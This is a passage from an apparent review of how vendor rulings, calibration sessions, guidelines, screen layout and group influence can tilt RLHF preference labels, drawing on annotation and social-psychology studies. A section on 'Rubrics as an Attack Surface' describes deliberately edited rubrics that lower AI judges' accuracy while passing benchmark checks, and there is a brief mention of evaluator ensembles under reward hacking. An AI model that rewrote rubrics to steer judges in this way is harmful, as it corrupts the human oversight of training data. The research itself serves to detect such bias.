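At 70%, agreement is only 2.4 percentage points higher than it was without a tilt. A client could easily attribute the increase to practice, but the final labels favour one kind of answer by about five to one.

The client would lose less information if it kept all five votes instead of only the winning label. Korn and Welty show that two items can have the same majority label even when raters were far more divided on one of them. They find that researchers often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. But if all the raters have learned the same ruling, adding more won't reveal a shared tilt and will only make the estimate of the 90% more precise.

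### Independent and common errors

Averaging reduces errors that annotators make independently. If one misreads the prompt, another clicks the wrong button, and a third dislikes bullet points, their errors tend to cancel out. An error that they all make in the same direction stays in the average.

Statisticians often express the effect of shared errors as a loss of raters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* raters make errors with the same correlation *r* between every pair, then:

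effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five raters count as five independent raters when *r* is 0 and as one when *r* is 1. As the client adds raters, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of only 0.1 it can never exceed ten.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this formula to annotators who work under shared conditions. In its example, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who supply preference data.

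A low effective number of independent raters only makes the average less precise, but a tilt moves the average itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that this can happen even when the raters are independent. If a fraction *f* of labels come from people whose chance of choosing an answer has shifted by *δ*, the average shifts by *f* × *δ*, regardless of how correlated the raters are. For example, if 20% of labels come from people whose chance has shifted by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, whether the workforce is equivalent to 1,000 independent raters or 25.

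They write about annotators' distress rather than vendors' rulings. They hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They set out a plan for an audit but don't claim to have found the effect in any workforce or model. The arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. If half of a vendor's annotators have learned a ruling that raises their chance of picking the favoured answer from 50% to 90%, the average across all its annotators rises by 20 points, even if those who learned the ruling never speak to each other.

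The annotators in the 1,000-comparison example are independent in this sense. Each makes a separate choice after learning the ruling, so five annotators provide five independent measurements. But they are measuring how people label under that ruling, while the client wants to know what its guidelines support.

The correlation appears when we compare the choices annotators would make under different leads. Suppose a lead is equally likely to rule in either direction, and annotators follow the ruling 90% of the time. Across the possible leads, the correlation between two annotators' choices on an ambiguous item is 0.64. By the formula above, 1,000 annotators under one lead provide about as much information as 1.6 independent readers of the guidelines.

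The value of agreement depends on where the annotators got their reading of the guidelines. Artstein and Poesio compare two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but when they do, an investor has more reason to trust them. Artstein and Poesio also recommend using more than two annotators, so that they are less likely to all share a deviant reading of the guidelines. The extra annotators are good protection against a misreading that one or two people arrive at by accident, but not against one that a trainer has taught to everyone.

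### Methods that infer the truth from agreement

Some clients use a more sophisticated method than a simple vote. The best-known is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, which estimates both the correct labels and each annotator's error rate without an answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, describes the procedure:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from the annotators' labels.
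2. Compare each annotator's labels with those estimates to get an error rate for each person.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

The Dawid-Skene method works well when annotators differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators who made more errors on one class of item than on the other. The method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

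*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the model's key assumption, that annotators' labels are independent of each other once the true label is known. If that holds, only the truth can make many annotators agree. A ruling gives them another reason to agree, but the model has no term for it, so their agreement counts as evidence that the favoured answer is correct.

The model can then penalise annotators who haven't adopted the ruling. In the 1,000-comparison example, an annotator who follows the ruling will match the consensus on roughly 94% of items. One who is just as accurate on the clear items but still splits evenly on the ambiguous ones will match it on roughly 82%. The second annotator's estimated error rate is nearly three times as high, so the model gives their labels less weight. A client that dismisses annotators with high estimated error rates would remove the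 people whose labels could have revealed the tilt.

A more basic limit is that the same votes could come from people who are usually right or usually wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the model fits an annotator's labels equally well if we swap the two possible labels and adjust the error rates to match. Statisticians choose between these explanations by assuming that at least some annotators are informative in the right direction. This is sensible for clear items, but for ambiguous items it amounts to assuming that the vendor's ruling was right.

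Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods of this kind can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when annotators have a persistent shared bias. In their example, an annotator comparing two answers prefers the longer one, although it is worse. Two reviewers who also tend to favour long answers then approve the choice. If the system treats their approvals as independent, its confidence rises with each one and it accepts the wrong label. More reviews of the same kind can't show whether the label is correct or the reviewers share a bias.

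Yang and colleagues' system keeps both explanations open and decides when to seek a different kind of evidence, such as a new label or a final decision by an arbitrator. It reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by 4.65% on average, compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. But its designers have to specify the possible biases and how they affect labels. They could list a preference for longer answers or for the first answer, but a client wouldn't know to list a ruling it had never seen. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar result for panels of AI judges, whose shared errors can't be identified from their scores without an outside reference or further assumptions.

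### Agreement through training and discussion

Researchers who developed agreement measures knew about this problem long before chatbots were trained on preference data. Krippendorff's rules call for at least three annotators who work independently from written instructions that the researcher fixed in advance. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, Krippendorff warns against violations such as giving annotators thorough but undocumented training, letting them discuss how to interpret the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. These practices produce "deceptively higher" agreement, which no longer indicates that other people could reproduce the labels from the instructions.

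These are also ordinary parts of a modern annotation project, where they are called onboarding and calibration sessions. After calibration, a high kappa shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that the client's guidelines led the annotators to those labels. To test that, the client would need a kappa from people who had read only the guidelines.

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) used the same reviews to refine its guidelines and to measure agreement. Two annotators drafted guidelines for rating academic reviews, then refined them by labelling 30 reviews and discussing the ambiguities. After training, a third annotator labelled the same 30. Average agreement among the three on three aspects of quality was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A single annotator then labelled each of the remaining 70 reviews. This isn't improper, but two of the three annotators had already discussed the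 30 reviews used to measure agreement, so the figure is weak evidence of how someone new would apply the guidelines to other reviews.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that agreement fell when a newcomer joined such a group. Three experienced annotators had reached 0.62 on AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. In the next round, the newcomer and two of the experienced annotators reached only 0.22. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have needed more training, or the experienced annotators may have developed a stricter idea of stigma than the guidelines required. The agreement figures fit either explanation.

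Riezler (2014) argues in *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* that agreement among trained annotators can be circular, and borrows an example from the philosophy of science to show how. Suppose we want to test the law of the lever on a balanced seesaw by weighing the children on it. If our only scales are beam scales, which rely on the same law, we have to assume the law in order to test it. A spring scale would avoid the problem.

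Expert annotators can be in a similar position, because they share unwritten knowledge about how to label. If that knowledge also shapes the model trained on their labels, the model's high accuracy shows only that people have applied the knowledge consistently. Riezler finds it ironic that researchers get the best agreement from experts and intensively trained annotators, the opposite of what Krippendorff recommends. He suggests using people with no specialist background, since researchers would then have to put everything that matters into the written instructions.

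Riezler was mainly concerned with experts who both labelled the data and designed the features that a model used. Reward models learn their own features, so that circularity is less of a worry today. A vendor can create another kind if the same people write the training material, the answer key and the rulings. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, checked its annotators against a second team with more training in the same guidelines. The annotators matched the second team's labels 91% of the time on average. This agreement is useful evidence that they understood the guidelines as the second team did, but it would have looked just as good if both teams had learned the same slanted reading.

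### Low agreement is also a problem

A vendor could fairly reply that clients have good reasons to want high agreement. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that low agreement can signal vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. When annotators disagree about whether an answer contains a factual error, some of them are wrong, and calibration sessions help to find those mistakes. Artstein and Poesio also doubt that all of Krippendorff's rules suit language datasets, because he wrote them for researchers who draw conclusions directly from the labelled texts.

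Calibration is worth keeping, but a single session can correct mistakes and create a tilt at the same time. Suppose the session in the 1,000-comparison example introduces the ruling and also raises each annotator's accuracy on clear items from 95% to 98%. Agreement then rises from 78.4% to 91.9%, and kappa reaches 0.84, which counts as "almost perfect". Fewer mistakes account for 3.9 of the 13.5 percentage points gained, and the ruling accounts for the other 9.6. A client who sees only the total increase can't tell how much came from each.

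If the client made the ruling, or would have approved it, those 9.6 points are a real improvement, because the annotators now follow the client's wishes more consistently. The agreement figures would be the same if the vendor had invented the ruling and the client would have rejected it.

A client also can't tell from agreement which way a calibration session moved the labels. When the two *BAIT* annotators looked for negativity bias, one marked it in 24 articles and the other in 11. They seem to have set different thresholds for the same cue. A discussion could persuade the first annotator to be stricter or the second to be more lenient. Kappa would rise either way, but the dataset would contain about twice as many examples of negativity bias if the second annotator became more lenient.

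*BAIT* reports agreement from before the annotators settled their differences, which keeps a record of how much they disagreed in good faith. A client can ask its vendor for agreement figures from before and after a calibration session, with clear and ambiguous items reported separately. If most of the increase comes from ambiguous items, the session mainly settled questions of interpretation, and the client should find out who answered them. To learn whether those answers lean in one direction, the client also needs labels from people who never attended the session.

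## How far do instructions and examples shift labels?

Researchers can measure the effect of instructions by giving the same items to separate groups, changing what one group reads or learns beforehand, and comparing the labels. Most such experiments have used simpler tasks than judging chatbot answers, usually deciding whether a social media post is hateful or offensive. Two teams collected preference data, but their annotators compared driving videos and moves in a computer game. A third had annotators judge real chatbot answers, but varied only the format of the question. None of these teams gave annotators slanted training in judging chatbot answers, so we have to estimate a vendor's influence from related experiments.

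### Detailed guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether written guidelines can replace annotators' own opinions. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision with only a short definition.

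| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two annotators. The short definition made no real difference, probably because annotators fell back on their own opinions when it didn't settle a case. The detailed guidelines cut disagreement by about three quarters, from 26.1% of posts for pairs of annotators who gave their own opinion to 6.3% for pairs who had the guidelines.

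The earlier example of 1,000 comparisons assumed that annotators follow a ruling 90% of the time, which cuts disagreement on ambiguous items from 50% to 18%. A 90% rate looks realistic for a yes-or-no question with thorough written guidance, but annotators might follow a ruling less closely when they have to weigh several qualities of a chatbot's answer at once.

We can use the published figures to estimate how far the labels moved in one direction, which higher agreement alone doesn't show. With two labels, Fleiss' kappa takes chance agreement to be p² + (1 − p)², where *p* is the overall share of one label. Solving for *p* shows that the rarer label made up about 20% of all labels when annotators gave their own opinion and about 17% when they followed the detailed guidelines. So the guidelines greatly increased agreement but barely changed the overall share of each label. They may have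 moved some posts from hateful to not hateful and others in the opposite direction.

Röttger and colleagues imposed a single view on purpose, and they recommend doing so when a company needs labels that follow its content policy. They see an advantage in writing the view down, because other people can then read and challenge it. A client loses that advantage if annotators learn the view from a trainer's spoken explanation.

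### Teaching annotators a rule for choosing

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* to show that training can also change preference data. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing one point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants watched two short clips of play and chose the one they preferred. Sometimes a careful person could prefer either clip, because the vehicle in one had scored more points so far while the vehicle in the other had made better decisions about where to go next.

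The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups until each had usable data from ten people. Everyone learned how the game worked. One group also learned to choose by points scored, and another learned to choose by how much each stretch of play had improved the vehicle's prospects. Both groups studied a detailed example and practised with feedback, much as new annotators do during onboarding. All participants then judged 50 pairs.

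Both trained groups' choices fitted their rule better than the untrained group's did (p < 0.01). However, the trained groups also answered a question worded to suit their rule, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of training and wording. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only ten people.

In a follow-up, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged another game with different scoring. Those who had learned to count points applied that rule to the new game, but those who had learned the more complicated rule did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the second group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. If the same holds for chatbot answers, annotators are more likely to apply a ruling to new kinds of request if it is simple, such as "respect the user's perspective", than if it takes effort to work out.

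In another experiment, about 40 people in each group saw the relevant number beside each clip, with no training or instruction to use it. Their choices still shifted towards it (p < 0.01). Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects, significant for some rules and settings but not others.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to improve the data by getting people's choices to fit the assumptions that preference-learning algorithms make about how people choose. They argue that their methods change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. A vendor's ruling could likewise change annotators' labels without changing their private opinions.

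### What annotators know and think about

Annotators' labels can also change when they learn something new about an item, even if nobody gives them a rule. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 138 people compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but it was faster in one clip of each pair and more cautious in the other. Before comparing the clips, a third of the participants watched a video of the car driving well, a third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

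People who had seen the crash were more likely to choose the cautious clip than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers also discarded many participants who failed quality checks and analysed only choices made with extremely high confidence. The evidence is therefore fairly weak, although the direction makes sense because it is safer to teach caution to a car that can't drive well.

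Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of what the system does, and warn that someone could steer the labels by choosing an unrepresentative one. On a chatbot project, a trainer who opened onboarding with the chatbot's most dangerous advice could make annotators overestimate how cautious it needs to be.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a larger shift after giving annotators accurate background information. Annotators of two widely used datasets had been more likely to label tweets as offensive or abusive if the tweets were in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are harmless. The researchers recruited separate groups of workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected five labels per group for each of 1,351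 tweets. One group received no extra information, one learned the likely dialect of each tweet, and one had to consider the likely race of each tweet's author.

Workers given no extra information said that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's race. Workers given no extra information found the tweets offensive themselves 26.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for those asked to consider race. The drop was smaller among workers told only the dialect and wasn't statistically significant.

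A brief piece of context changed the share of "yes" answers by up to 12 percentage points, although nobody had told the workers to be lenient. Sap and colleagues intended the context to reduce a racial bias, and many clients would welcome the result. The researchers caution that three quarters of their workers were white, and that a wish not to appear prejudiced may have influenced some answers.

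Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked annotators about their own lives rather than giving them information about the posts. Each of the 104 annotators rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. Before rating anything, 60 of them read a neutral story about a local dispute and discussed their connection to the subject with an AI interviewer for about five turns. The software then summarised each conversation in the first person, and the annotators could consult their summary as they worked.

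The average harm rating was 3.12 after the interview, compared with 2.78 among the 44 annotators who went straight to the ratings. Annotators called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful after the interview and 9.5% without it. The interview may have reminded people of relevant experience, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Munir and colleagues favour the first explanation because agreement between annotators fell, from an alpha of 0.111 to 0.066, when a shared guess should have raised it. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, since some people may have guessed and others not. Munir and colleagues also chose posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

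Munir and colleagues' annotators rated posts as more harmful on average but agreed less about which ones were harmful. Teaching everyone one rule tends to make their labels more alike, so a client might look for a tilt by checking for a suspicious rise in agreement. A client that checked only for that would miss a shift like this.

### Examples and wording that annotators copy

People who write instructions can also influence annotators without meaning to. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions that workers had written for language models. On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions followed a single pattern, such as starting with "How many". The same patterns appeared in 60.5% of the questions workers then wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, all the examples used "How long", and so did 87.6% of the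 workers' questions, although the workers could have asked "What is the duration of" or "For how much time".

Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets, to check whether some subjects just lend themselves to a particular kind of question. The dominant pattern was much less common without examples, so the examples were at least partly responsible. More examples didn't necessarily help. In five datasets whose instructions contained relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in workers' questions than in the instructions.

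Hansen and Søgaard's study of the word "like" shows how a word can spread from guidelines to the people who read them, and then to the people they talk to. The guidelines taught assistants how to ask members of the public about films, and 20 of their 324 words were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of conversations. When they did, the other person also used it in 58% of first replies. Hansen and Søgaard then collected 120 answers to questions that used "like", "love" or "prefer", and found that people tended to repeat whichever verb they had read.

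This repetition made a model trained on the conversations look better than it was. The model had to recognise when someone expressed a preference about films. Its score fell by 5.3 points when the researchers replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about", the largest drop among four replacements. Changing "like" to "love" lowered the score by only about a quarter of a point.

The model scored 13.2 points lower on Reddit comments about films than on the original test data. Guidelines can explain only part of this gap, because people write differently on Reddit for many reasons unrelated to them. When the researchers retrained the model on conversations with more varied verbs, it regained 1.6 points, though a fuller correction might have recovered more.

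Hansen and Søgaard also looked at about 900 conversations about booking cinema tickets. The organisers had written two sets of guidelines, which listed the booking details in different orders. Speakers mentioned the film before the city 75% of the time under one set and 57% under the other. The guidelines made little difference to how often they mentioned the film before the cinema (88% and 86%). Instructions seem to have most influence where people don't already have a strong habit, which fits the idea that rulings work best on ambiguous items.

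The effects on wording in these datasets were accidental, and they concern what people write, not which answer they prefer. These findings apply most directly when a vendor's annotators write model answers for a client. For preference data, they suggest only that annotators notice superficial features of examples, not just the lesson the trainer intended.

### Screens, order and the form of the question

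Even the layout of the labelling screen affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task and collected three labels per version for each of 3,000 tweets. All annotators read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. One version asked about both categories on one screen. Two versions asked about them on consecutive screens, in opposite orders. In the other two, annotators labelled all their tweets for one category and then for the other.

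Annotators found hate speech in 26.8% of cases when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, but in 33.5% when they checked all their tweets for hate speech first. The figures for offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Kern and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second.

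These differences of about seven percentage points came from screen design choices that few clients would think of as instructions. On an ordinary project, such effects would usually be accidental. Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across versions and found only modest agreement on hate speech, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of this disagreement would have appeared even between two groups using the same screen, because one person's answer can change the majority label when only three people label a tweet.

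The order of the items may matter too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who reported giving texts lower scores after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. Each annotator on that project saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects would mostly cancel out, but annotators who all saw the same order would share them.

For chatbot answers, the most direct evidence on question format comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They gave 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data to 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators judged the same pairs in two ways on separate occasions, rating each answer from 1 to 5 and comparing the two answers directly, with the option of choosing neither.

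A person's ratings implied the same choice as their direct comparison only 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.50). Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and people picked opposite answers in about 12% of cases. Agreement between annotators was similar in both formats, at 54% for ratings and 59% for direct comparisons. A client who looked only at agreement between annotators could therefore assume the formats were interchangeable.

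Dsouza and Kovatchev also found little overlap between the pairs that caused strong disagreement in the two formats. The overlap score was 0.25, where 1 means the two sets are identical. So a client can't make a permanent list of ambiguous items, because ambiguity depends partly on the question.

The annotators didn't repeat either format, so some of the mismatch could be the ordinary inconsistency people sometimes show on even the simplest items. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Dsouza and Kovatchev's result shows that preference labels can change easily, but not that either format shifts them in a particular direction.

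Annotators may also fail to notice a change in their own labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice that researchers had swapped their preferences. If this is common, when a reviewer returns a label with the opposite answer marked as correct, the annotator may not remember having had a different view.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the choice of annotators can reverse 18.6% of majority verdicts, but this finding doesn't directly concern preference data. It comes from a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than comparing two answers.

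The researchers measured consistency by looking for similar prompts that the same person had rated differently. For example, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of the same request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65, so removing them moved the verdicts towards "harmful". If their lapses had been random, removing them would have made the ratings more precise without pushing them up or down.

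The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift in the average rating caused by filtering. But if both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that, about 6.6 points. This doesn't affect the 18.6% figure, which the researchers report separately.

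The tilt was an accidental result of a filter that most clients would welcome. A vendor could apply the same filter in good faith and truthfully report that it had removed unreliable workers. Checking the workforce's make-up might not reveal the change either, since annotators' demographics, political views and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency.

However, the more consistent annotators may have been right. Someone who gives opposite ratings to the same dangerous request has made at least one mistake, and a client might prefer the stricter verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their result shows that a quality check can shift labels in one direction, so a client needs to compare the labels from before and after filtering, as well as the consistency of the remaining annotators.

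### Rewording an AI judge's rubric

Researchers can test the effect of wording more precisely with AI judges, because they can give the same model the same comparisons and change only the rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, using preference data about the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers. They studied a common workflow in which a developer improves a rubric, checks it against human choices on a benchmark (a fixed set of test comparisons) and then uses it on other data. Accuracy here means how often the AI judge agreed with the human annotators.

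In one test, the researchers refined the rubric using only the benchmark and did not try to change the judge's choices elsewhere. They repeated this for four combinations of a benchmark and other data. The main judge was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model.

| Benchmark and other data | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 73.8% | 61.9% → 60.4% |
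| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 73.8% | 59.1% → 58.2% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% → 72.2% | 82.6% → 85.0% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% → 68.7% | 69.8% → 65.1% |

The benchmark score rose every time, but accuracy on the other data fell in three of the four cases. The researchers also gave the same rubrics to two other models. Across all three judges and four combinations, accuracy on the other data fell seven times, rose four times and stayed the same once. The largest fall was 4.7 percentage points and the largest rise was 8.1. Ordinary refinement can therefore change an AI judge's choices by accident, but most of these changes were small and some made the judge more accurate.

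Deliberate edits had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on other data by up to 27.9 percentage points while accuracy on the benchmark stayed about the same. In blind comparisons, human readers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. Each comparison had only 30 evaluations, but the result suggests that a client can't rely on reading a rubric to learn how a judge will apply it.

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards against the edited rubrics. They gave the judge worked examples that matched the human choices, took a majority vote of three AI judges, and accepted a rubric only if it also kept its accuracy on a second benchmark. The figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy the main judge still lost on the other data.

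| Safeguard | Ultra-Real | Ultra-Creative | SafeRLHF-RMB | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.6 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| Worked examples | 9.0 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 7.1 |
| Vote of three judges | 5.8 | 4.1 | 25.7 | 7.0 |
| Second benchmark | 4.3 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 4.8 |

Worked examples made little difference, and in one case the loss was slightly larger with them. Voting helped noticeably on only one combination, probably because the AI judges followed the same rubric and so made many of the same mistakes, as human annotators would if they had all learned the same ruling.

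The second benchmark roughly halved the loss on both helpfulness combinations and reduced it by about a third on one of the two harmlessness combinations. It had no effect on the other, where the loss stayed at 27.9 points. Another benchmark presumably helps only if it includes the kinds of comparison on which the new wording changes the judge's choice, and a client that doesn't know what changed can't be sure of picking such a benchmark.

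## What do group discussion and rater training do to individual judgement?

Annotators learn how to judge from written instructions, their trainers and one another. In a calibration session, they hear other people's labels, defend their own and leave with a common answer. Experiments since the 1930s suggest that a group's effect on individual judgement depends on how clear the item is. People who can't check who is right tend to drift towards a common standard, often without noticing, and keep using it when they are alone again. If the right answer is plain, most people give it most of the time, although a group can still get many of them to say something false.

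### How groups settle on a standard

Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, used an illusion to study judgements that people can't check. A stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, because there is nothing else in view to compare it with. Sherif tested 19 people alone and asked each for 100 estimates of how far it had moved. Each settled into a personal range, but one person's median estimate was 0.36 inches and another's was 9.62 inches.

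Sherif then formed eight pairs and eight groups of three, whose members called out their estimates in any order. In half of the groups, members judged alone for one session and then together for three. In the other half, they judged together for three sessions and then alone.

In the four pairs whose partners started alone, the two partners' medians were 4.4 inches apart on average. By their third session together, the gap had shrunk to about half an inch. Partners in the other four pairs, who started together, were less than a tenth of an inch apart in their first session. When they judged alone on a later day, they were still only 0.45 inches apart. The groups of three showed a similar pattern.

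The samples were small, but the order of the sessions seems to matter. Sherif concluded that a group has less influence over people who have already formed their own standard. A new annotator who first sees ambiguous items during onboarding hasn't yet formed such a standard.

Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them. If annotators are no more aware of such influence, a client would learn little by asking them whether a calibration session changed their minds.

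### Planting a standard

Nobody chose the standards these groups arrived at. In a later experiment, reported in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif tested whether one person could introduce a standard on purpose. Seven participants each judged the light with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenter. Each partner kept their own estimates within an inch of an assigned figure, which was different for each pair, and let the participant speak first at least half the time. The participants then judged the light again without the partner.

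| Partner's assigned figure (inches) | Participant's median with the partner | Participant's median alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.36 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 4.61 | 4.57 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 5.42 |
| 7 | 5.94 | 6.18 |
| 8 | 7.40 | 7.83 |

There was no comparison group, but the medians rose in the same order as the assigned figures, which would happen by chance only once in 5,040 times. Participants also followed the planted standard more closely after the partner left. The share of their estimates within an inch of the assigned figure rose from 67% to 82%.

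One participant's written comments suggest why. He resented his partner's monotonous estimates and thought he had exaggerated his own to avoid being swayed. On the second day he felt more independent, yet his estimates moved closer to the partner's. Sherif suggested that people dislike appearing to give in, so they may accept a suggestion only after the person who made it has gone. An annotator who argues against a ruling in a meeting could still follow it later when working at home.

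Sherif reports that an experimenter could shift estimates without a planted partner. Telling someone "you are underestimating the distances" tended to raise their estimates from about three inches to five or six. A team lead who tells annotators they are being too harsh on friendly answers makes the same kind of remark, and it may never appear in a written ruling.

First suggestions can also be hard to replace. In the 1935 study, Sherif told 17 people which way the light would move, and 87% of their judgements followed the suggestion. At least a week later, he suggested the opposite direction to the Harvard participants, and he used essentially the same procedure with those at Columbia. Only 65% of the judgements across the two groups followed the second suggestion. Some annotators may likewise keep applying a vendor's ruling after the client has corrected it.

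Sherif warned against reading too much into the planted standards. He called them fragile and somewhat artificial, and thought they might break down after enough judgements.

### How long a planted standard survives

Annotation projects constantly gain and lose workers, so a shared bias lasts only if new workers pick it up. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used a visual illusion to test whether a group's bias could outlast its original members, as Baum, Richerson and colleagues describe in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*. Most members of the starting groups were confederates, who worked for the experimenters and publicly gave exaggerated estimates. The few real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the members one by one with new participants. The exaggeration persisted for several replacements after the last confederate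 left, but the estimates gradually returned to normal.

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone couldn't preserve an arbitrary belief indefinitely, because each newcomer's own perception pulled the group back a little. So if a vendor's lead made one biased ruling and then left, new annotators would probably dilute its effect. But the groups in the experiment had no answer key, no clarification tracker and no reviewers to send back estimates that weren't exaggerated. A vendor can use all three tools to teach the ruling to every newcomer.

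Baum and colleagues tested what keeps a group's habits going in an experiment with 278 students. Groups of four repeatedly chose between red and blue word puzzles, and every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced one member. A red puzzle paid each person 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a compulsory break. Puzzles took about a minute, so choosing only red would earn each person roughly $1.20 in 12 minutes. Choosing only blue would earn about $1.50 with one-minute breaks but 75 cents with three-minute breaks.

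With three-minute breaks, all six groups strongly preferred red by the time they had replaced three members. With one-minute breaks, blue was the better choice, but groups preferred it only weakly and often switched. Experienced members also explained the task to newcomers, and the researchers called wrong explanations "mythology".

Groups can correct a bad habit when it noticeably harms them. But a biased ruling usually harms the client and its users, not the annotator who follows it. The annotator's feedback comes from reviewers, who will reward them for following the ruling.

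A ruling may also become stricter as people repeat it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), researchers passed short texts along chains of participants. The texts described dangers, not rules. One said only that purple berries were poisonous to a fictional group of creatures. New social norms could still emerge as participants passed the texts on. Trainers who pass on a lead's advice that long warnings can annoy users might similarly turn it into a rule against warnings.

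### When the right answer is plain

Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) describes an easy task in which participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. They answered after hearing several confederates unanimously choose a wrong one. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time on these trials. About three quarters did so at least once, according to *Would You Go Along With The Crowd*, whereas 35 of 37 people who judged the lines alone made no mistakes.

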